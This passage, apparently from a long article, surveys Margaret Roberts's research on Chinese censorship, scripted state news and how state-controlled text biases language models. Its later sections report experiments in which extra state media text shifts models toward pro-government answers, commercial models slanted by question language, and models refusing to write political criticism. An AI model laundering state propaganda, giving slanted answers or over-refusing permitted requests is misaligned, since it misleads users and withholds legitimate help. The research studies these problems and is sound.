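The team compared Chinese Wikipedia with Wikipedia in the languages of other countries that had early outbreaks. Views of pages about past Chinese leaders rose 42 percent more than views of the rest of Chinese Wikipedia. The equivalent figures were 21 percent in German and 17 percent in Italian, while in Russian and Persian views of such pages fell relative to the rest. The Chinese increase therefore differed from the German and Italian ones only in degree. The page counts also include views from Chinese speakers in Taiwan and elsewhere, so the Twitter data are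 better evidence about the mainland.

Reading blocked sources does not necessarily turn people against the government. Roberts told Chen in September 2020 that online surveys in China had found rising trust in the government. She guessed that people credited it with controlling the virus.

### Free access for Beijing students

If friction keeps people from foreign news, removing that friction should lead them to read more of it. The economists Chen and Yang (2019) tested this in a field experiment between 2015 and 2017, reported in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They randomly assigned 1,400 university students in Beijing either to keep their usual censored internet or to receive free uncensored access, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions.

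Free access alone did not lead students to read politically sensitive news. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, some students were also temporarily paid $2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. These students went on reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and by the end 23 percent of those newly exposed to it were spending $4.50 a month of their own money on access. The American Economic Association reports that the students who had been paid also became more pessimistic about the economy and trusted the government less, and that more of them planned to leave the country.

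The result suggests that low demand matters at least as much as friction for political news. This is consistent with *Censored*, because Roberts's argument depends on low demand. A small obstacle stops only people who don't much want what it blocks. In simplified form, a person evades the firewall if v > c, where v is the value they expect from everything it blocks and c is the effort and money needed to get through. Chen and Yang cut c almost to zero, but v was close to zero too for most students. The Instagram block and the epidemic raised v, and millions of people evaded the firewall.

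Censorship may also keep v low. People who have never read a foreign newspaper can't easily judge its value to them, and the students who kept reading after the payments ended had apparently underestimated it. The experiment left one kind of friction in place. Students with a free VPN still had to find out what was worth reading, and Yang told the association that "we need to tell people where to look."

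Chen and Yang found that the students passed on only a little of what they learned to others, and concluded from a simple model that China's censorship could survive even if many people gained uncensored access.

### Scripted news

People who don't look for foreign news depend on Chinese media. In *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), Hannah Waight, Yin Yuan, Roberts and Stewart measured how much of its news is scripted, meaning that the government writes it and newspapers reprint it on government orders with only light changes.

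A scripted article looks like any other on its own, but newspapers that use the same script print nearly the same sentences. The team searched 11 million articles published between 2012 and 2022 in 46 local Party and commercial papers, looking for groups of articles that appeared on the same day and shared much of their wording. They counted a group as scripted if at least 10 papers carried a version of the article.

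Newspapers also share text voluntarily, such as when they buy weather or soccer reports from an agency. The team found that such reports rarely appear in ten papers at once. The threshold could still wrongly include an unusually popular agency story, and it probably misses scripts that went to only a few papers. The team also checked their method against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives, some of which order papers to run a particular article. These directives are a useful check, though nobody knows how representative they are.

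On 90 percent of days, the vast majority of Party papers carried at least one scripted article. SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice* reports that scripted news grew from 6.1 to 7.8 percent of all articles in Party papers between 2012 and 2022. Part of that increase may reflect a fall in the number of other articles, since the papers shrank. The rise in the scripted share of their front pages, from 6.7 percent in 2012 to 20.3 percent in 2021, is much harder to explain that way. Papers also made fewer changes to the scripts.

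Xi took power in 2012, so nearly the whole period falls under his rule. The data show that scripting grew while he was in charge, but include too little from before 2012 to tell whether the growth began with him.

Scripts were most common in news about diplomacy, where they made up about 41 percent of articles, but they also covered crime, disasters and daily life. One from May 2012 is a factual account of heavy rain and the emergency response. Commercial papers carried scripts too, although less often than Party papers.

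The team also examined how 708 newspapers covered the start of the COVID-19 epidemic. Until a few days before Wuhan's lockdown, the papers together printed fewer than 50 articles a day about the virus, nearly all of them scripted. After the lockdown they printed 10,000 to 15,000 a day, and the government still supplied some of the text, including case counts and information about treatments.

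## From 2021: how state control of text reaches AI models

Since 2021, Roberts and her co-authors have studied how censorship and propaganda affect AI. Companies train language software on text collected from the internet, and the Chinese government has shaped much of the text available in Chinese. Censorship and propaganda can therefore affect people who use the software, even if they never read the text it was trained on.

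### Two encyclopedias

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts compared language software based on Chinese Wikipedia with software based on Baidu Baike, a similar site run by the search company Baidu. Chinese Wikipedia is uncensored, but the Great Firewall has blocked it since 2015, leaving it with fewer readers and contributors. Baidu Baike had 16 million entries by 2019, about 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Baidu reviews every edit before publishing it, and on subjects such as national leaders it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry called "June Fourth Movement", about the 1989 protests, the site returned an error.

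They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar contexts get similar lists. If each list is drawn as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are: 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Yang and Roberts gave each political word t a score:

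s(t) = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words

Suppose "democracy" has an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with words like "stability" and 0.20 with words like "chaos" in one encyclopedia. Its score is the difference, 0.10. If the averages in another encyclopedia are 0.15 and 0.25, its score there is −0.10, which means "democracy" has a more negative association in that encyclopedia.

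They used two sets of positive and negative words. One set came from themes of Party propaganda, with stability and prosperity as positive and chaos and decline as negative. The other was a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words. The table shows some of the differences, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that Baidu Baike was more favorable than Wikipedia. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one.

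| Subject | Propaganda words | General words |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the Party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the Party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Freedom was more closely associated with disorder in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, but it was not more closely associated with disapproving words in general. Yang and Roberts expected Baidu Baike to be less favorable to people the Party denounces, but they found this only with the propaganda words. They suspect that Baidu Baike contained too little about dissidents for the software to learn a clear association. Of 18 denounced people, two-thirds had more links from Wikipedia pages than from Baidu Baike pages, although Wikipedia is much smaller.

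To see whether this matters in use, they trained programs to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labeled headlines and changing only the embeddings. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 82.8 percent with Baidu Baike and 81.6 percent with Wikipedia for the best type of program, so a developer who checked only that would not have noticed that the programs made different mistakes. Programs using Baidu Baike tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy and collective action more negatively than those using Wikipedia, and headlines about people the Party praises more positively. One headline reported the hope of Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, that Hong Kong could become as democratic as Taiwan. A program using Baidu Baike labeled it negative, while its Wikipedia counterpart and the human labelers called it positive.

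The effect was modest in the best program, where the gap for headlines about freedom was about a third as large as in the simplest one. Yang and Roberts also could not separate the effect of censorship from the effects of other differences between the encyclopedias, such as who writes for them. Censorship influences who writes for them too, so nobody knows what an uncensored Baidu Baike would look like.

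### The contest over the open web

Large language models learn from far more than encyclopedias. Yang and Roberts discussed this wider problem in "The Authoritarian Data Problem", a 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*. Waight, Yang and colleagues cite the essay in their 2026 *Nature* article, *State media control influences large language models*, when they argue that authoritarian governments may be especially well placed to shape the text on the open web.

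The article gives two reasons. A government that controls the media can coordinate its messages and crowd out other voices, which makes its messages more likely to end up in training data. State media also don't face the financial pressure that has weakened newspapers in democracies, so they can keep their articles free to read. Many independent publishers charge for access, and the *New York Times* has sued to stop AI companies from using its work.

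### Six studies of state media and AI

Seven researchers, including Roberts, designed the research for the *Nature* paper. Waight, Yang and Yin Yuan did the analysis, and Stewart wrote the main text. Companies don't disclose what they train their commercial models on, so the team combined direct evidence from open data with indirect evidence from the models' answers.

In the first study, the team searched for state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. They compared its documents with 530,694 scripted news articles from the 2025 study of Chinese newspapers and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX.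 Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the rate ranged from 3 to 24 percent. For soccer and weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the cutoff. One judged that 86 percent involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did. Most matches were partial. For example, a web page might contain a few official paragraphs among other material. Only 12 percent of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copied text.

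The 3.1 million matches are 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, but that comparison counts copied passages for state media and not for Wikipedia. The fairer ratio is 12 to 1, which the team found when it looked for passages from both.

The second study tested commercial models for signs that they had been trained on the same text. The team selected 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that their training data included such language, though the test cannot measure how much.

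### Why the team trained on three kinds of text

The third study tested whether state-coordinated media changes a model's answers. The team used Llama 2, a Meta model that anyone can download and that had learned from very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- scripted news
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar to the scripted ones in topic, year and length
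- general web text from CulturaX, without documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

They then trained every version in English to answer questions. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether the answers about China were more favorable to the government than those of a Llama 2 model trained without the extra Chinese text.

All three sets made the model's answers more favorable to the government, and scripted news had the largest effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80 percent of the time. The team compared scripted news with the general web text to check whether any Chinese text would have the same effect, and with the second set to check whether other state-controlled coverage of similar subjects would.

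The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" after training on 64,000 documents illustrate the difference.

| Extra Chinese text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

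The gap between scripted and other state-controlled news measures only the added effect of scripting. It probably understates the full effect of state control, because the government also influences the newspapers in the second set and censors much of the web text in the third.

The experiment also exaggerates the influence of the Chinese documents because Llama 2 was trained on them last, and models tend to be influenced more by what they learn late in training. The team got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1, but they don't know how closely either experiment resembles commercial training.

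### Asking in two languages

Training on scripted news changed answers most in Chinese and to some extent in Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, they should also be more favorable to China's government when asked in Chinese than in English.

For the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in a single language without knowing which answer came from which version of the question. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

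The team then used AI models to judge answers to a larger set of questions. The share of answers about China that were more favorable in Chinese ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real people. The team took 822 questions from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of the questions mentioned Xi or the Party, and the team found the same pattern. They also examined what Chinese-language users asked ChatGPT about politics. Half of these requests were for text such as school essays and work documents, so any slant could also end up in what people write.

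In the sixth study, the team compared 37 countries. Each is home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its national language, so its own media probably supply much of the text in that language. The team asked about 134 political questions per country in both English and the national language. Where Reporters Without Borders rated press freedom lower, answers in the national language were more favorable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favorable. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways that affect the text available in their languages.

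### Newer models

The team ran its audits between November 2023 and February 2025, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. In 2026 the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team's *Model Audit* reports that every model was still more favorable to China's leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the national language was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. *Cross-National Audit* explains that the team dropped questions from this analysis if a model refused to answer them in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused about a third of them.

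The newer models also completed many more of the state media phrases from memory, though some of this increase may come from a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the team told the new models to continue the text without comment, let them write up to four times as much, and accepted a match anywhere in the answer. Longer answers give more chances for a match. Comparing phrases within the same model is safer, and by that comparison the newer models still completed state media phrases at least as often as general web phrases.

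Comparing a model's answers in two languages can miss a slant that is present in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were more favorable in Chinese than in English only 59 percent of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favorable.

### Other explanations

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study's results have other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six studies together. The weakest step in the argument is extending the Llama result to commercial models, because nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with an otherwise identical one that was not trained on state-coordinated media. People writing in Chinese may also be more positive about China for reasons unrelated to the state. The Llama experiment addresses this objection, but only for small models.

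A benchmark on Taiwan suggests that training data does not fully explain the political slant of Chinese models. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in both Chinese and English. Answers passed only if they recognized Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided Beijing's claims. DeepSeek Chat gave passing answers to five questions in Chinese but only one in English. If slanted Chinese text were the only cause, the model would probably have done worse in Chinese. Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have deliberately tuned the model's English answers for foreign audiences, but calls this speculative.

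The evidence for that pattern is thin. Only three of the six Chinese models did worse in English, two of them by a single question. Ko reports that DeepSeek's gap is statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the calculation depends on four questions whose results differed between the two languages. An exact test, better suited to so few questions, gives p = 0.125. Ko also asked the Chinese questions in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, so the models' answers may have drawn on Taiwanese writing. Several Western models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, did slightly worse in Chinese, as Waight and colleagues would predict, although GPT-5.2 passed every question in both languages.

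Models can also help a government by refusing to criticize it. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticizing governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of requests about countries that don't. When models advised against protesting restrictive governments, they often cited the legal risks and danger to protesters rather than the governments' merits.

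This looks more like excessive caution than absorbed propaganda. However, a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of what caused its answer, and the board could not tell whether the cause was training data, later adjustments by the companies or deliberate restrictions. Its findings make it more plausible that restrictive governments benefit from how models behave, but the board did not test whether state media contributes to this.

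### State media in 136 countries

Waight and colleagues expect media control to have the most influence in languages that are rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to look for such cases. The researchers extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another open collection of web text. They count independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, but label them separately from outlets under government control.

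State media supplied 17.8 percent of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. More than half of those pages came from controlled outlets. For Chinese, the share was 0.2 percent. This is consistent with the 1.64 percent in the *Nature* study because Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own websites, not copies elsewhere. Counting only the 12 percent of matches from known government and news sites lowers the *Nature* figure to about 0.2 percent too, though the two collections differ.

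In English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, but state media as a whole remained well below 1 percent of English pages. Li and colleagues attribute the last sharp rise to independent publishers blocking web crawlers, which supports the argument that free access gives state media an advantage.

They also found that state media can influence AI systems that look up documents before answering, as many do, even if it is removed from the training data. The team gave four models state media articles and asked which country owned disputed territories. The answers moved toward the claims of the country whose media the models were given, most strongly when the articles were in English and written for foreigners.

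### Laundering, training data and neutrality

Roberts has set out her main views on AI with co-authors. In the *Nature* article, the seven researchers warn that models can "launder" state messages. A reader of a Party newspaper knows who published it, whereas a chatbot can repeat the same claims in a neutral tone without naming the source. The researchers think state influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional, but that governments now have a reason to publish with AI models in mind. They want developers to examine training data in every language more carefully.

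It is less clear what developers should aim for. Yang and Roberts had already asked in 2021 what "unbiased" would mean for attitudes toward democracy or surveillance. Their only answer was a collection of text that excluded no ideas in advance, and they noted that missing perspectives are hard to identify and restore afterwards.

Roberts and Pan returned to the question with ten other researchers in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025). They argue that every way of handling a political question involves taking some position. A moderate answer is a political view, and saying nothing favors whichever side is stronger. The people and text that train a model also have biases. Neutrality isn't always desirable either, since giving every side equal space can mean including poor information. But some models can be more neutral than others, and the team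 proposes eight ways to bring a model closer to neutrality.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Unhelpful |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without a direct answer | Can confuse users |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long answers; weak views may look strong |
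| One answer | Output transparency | Labeling an answer's bias | The bias remains |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whatever information accompanies the question | Less choice for users |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Matching the system to the user's own views | Not impartial |
| One system | System transparency | Disclosing the system's overall bias | The bias remains |
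| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Having many models with different views | Hard for users to interpret |

They also tested nine models on 7,314 political questions. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), refusing to answer scored perfectly on safety but poorly on usefulness, while presenting several views was fair but risked overloading the reader.

Uniform neutrality is the technique closest to the *Nature* findings. Fisher and colleagues write it as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that system M should give about the same answer to question x whether the accompanying information is K or L. If the user's language counts as such information, a model that praises the Party more in Chinese than in English fails this test. But a company could pass it by making a model equally favorable to the Party in both languages, so developers would still need to examine their models' training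 data.
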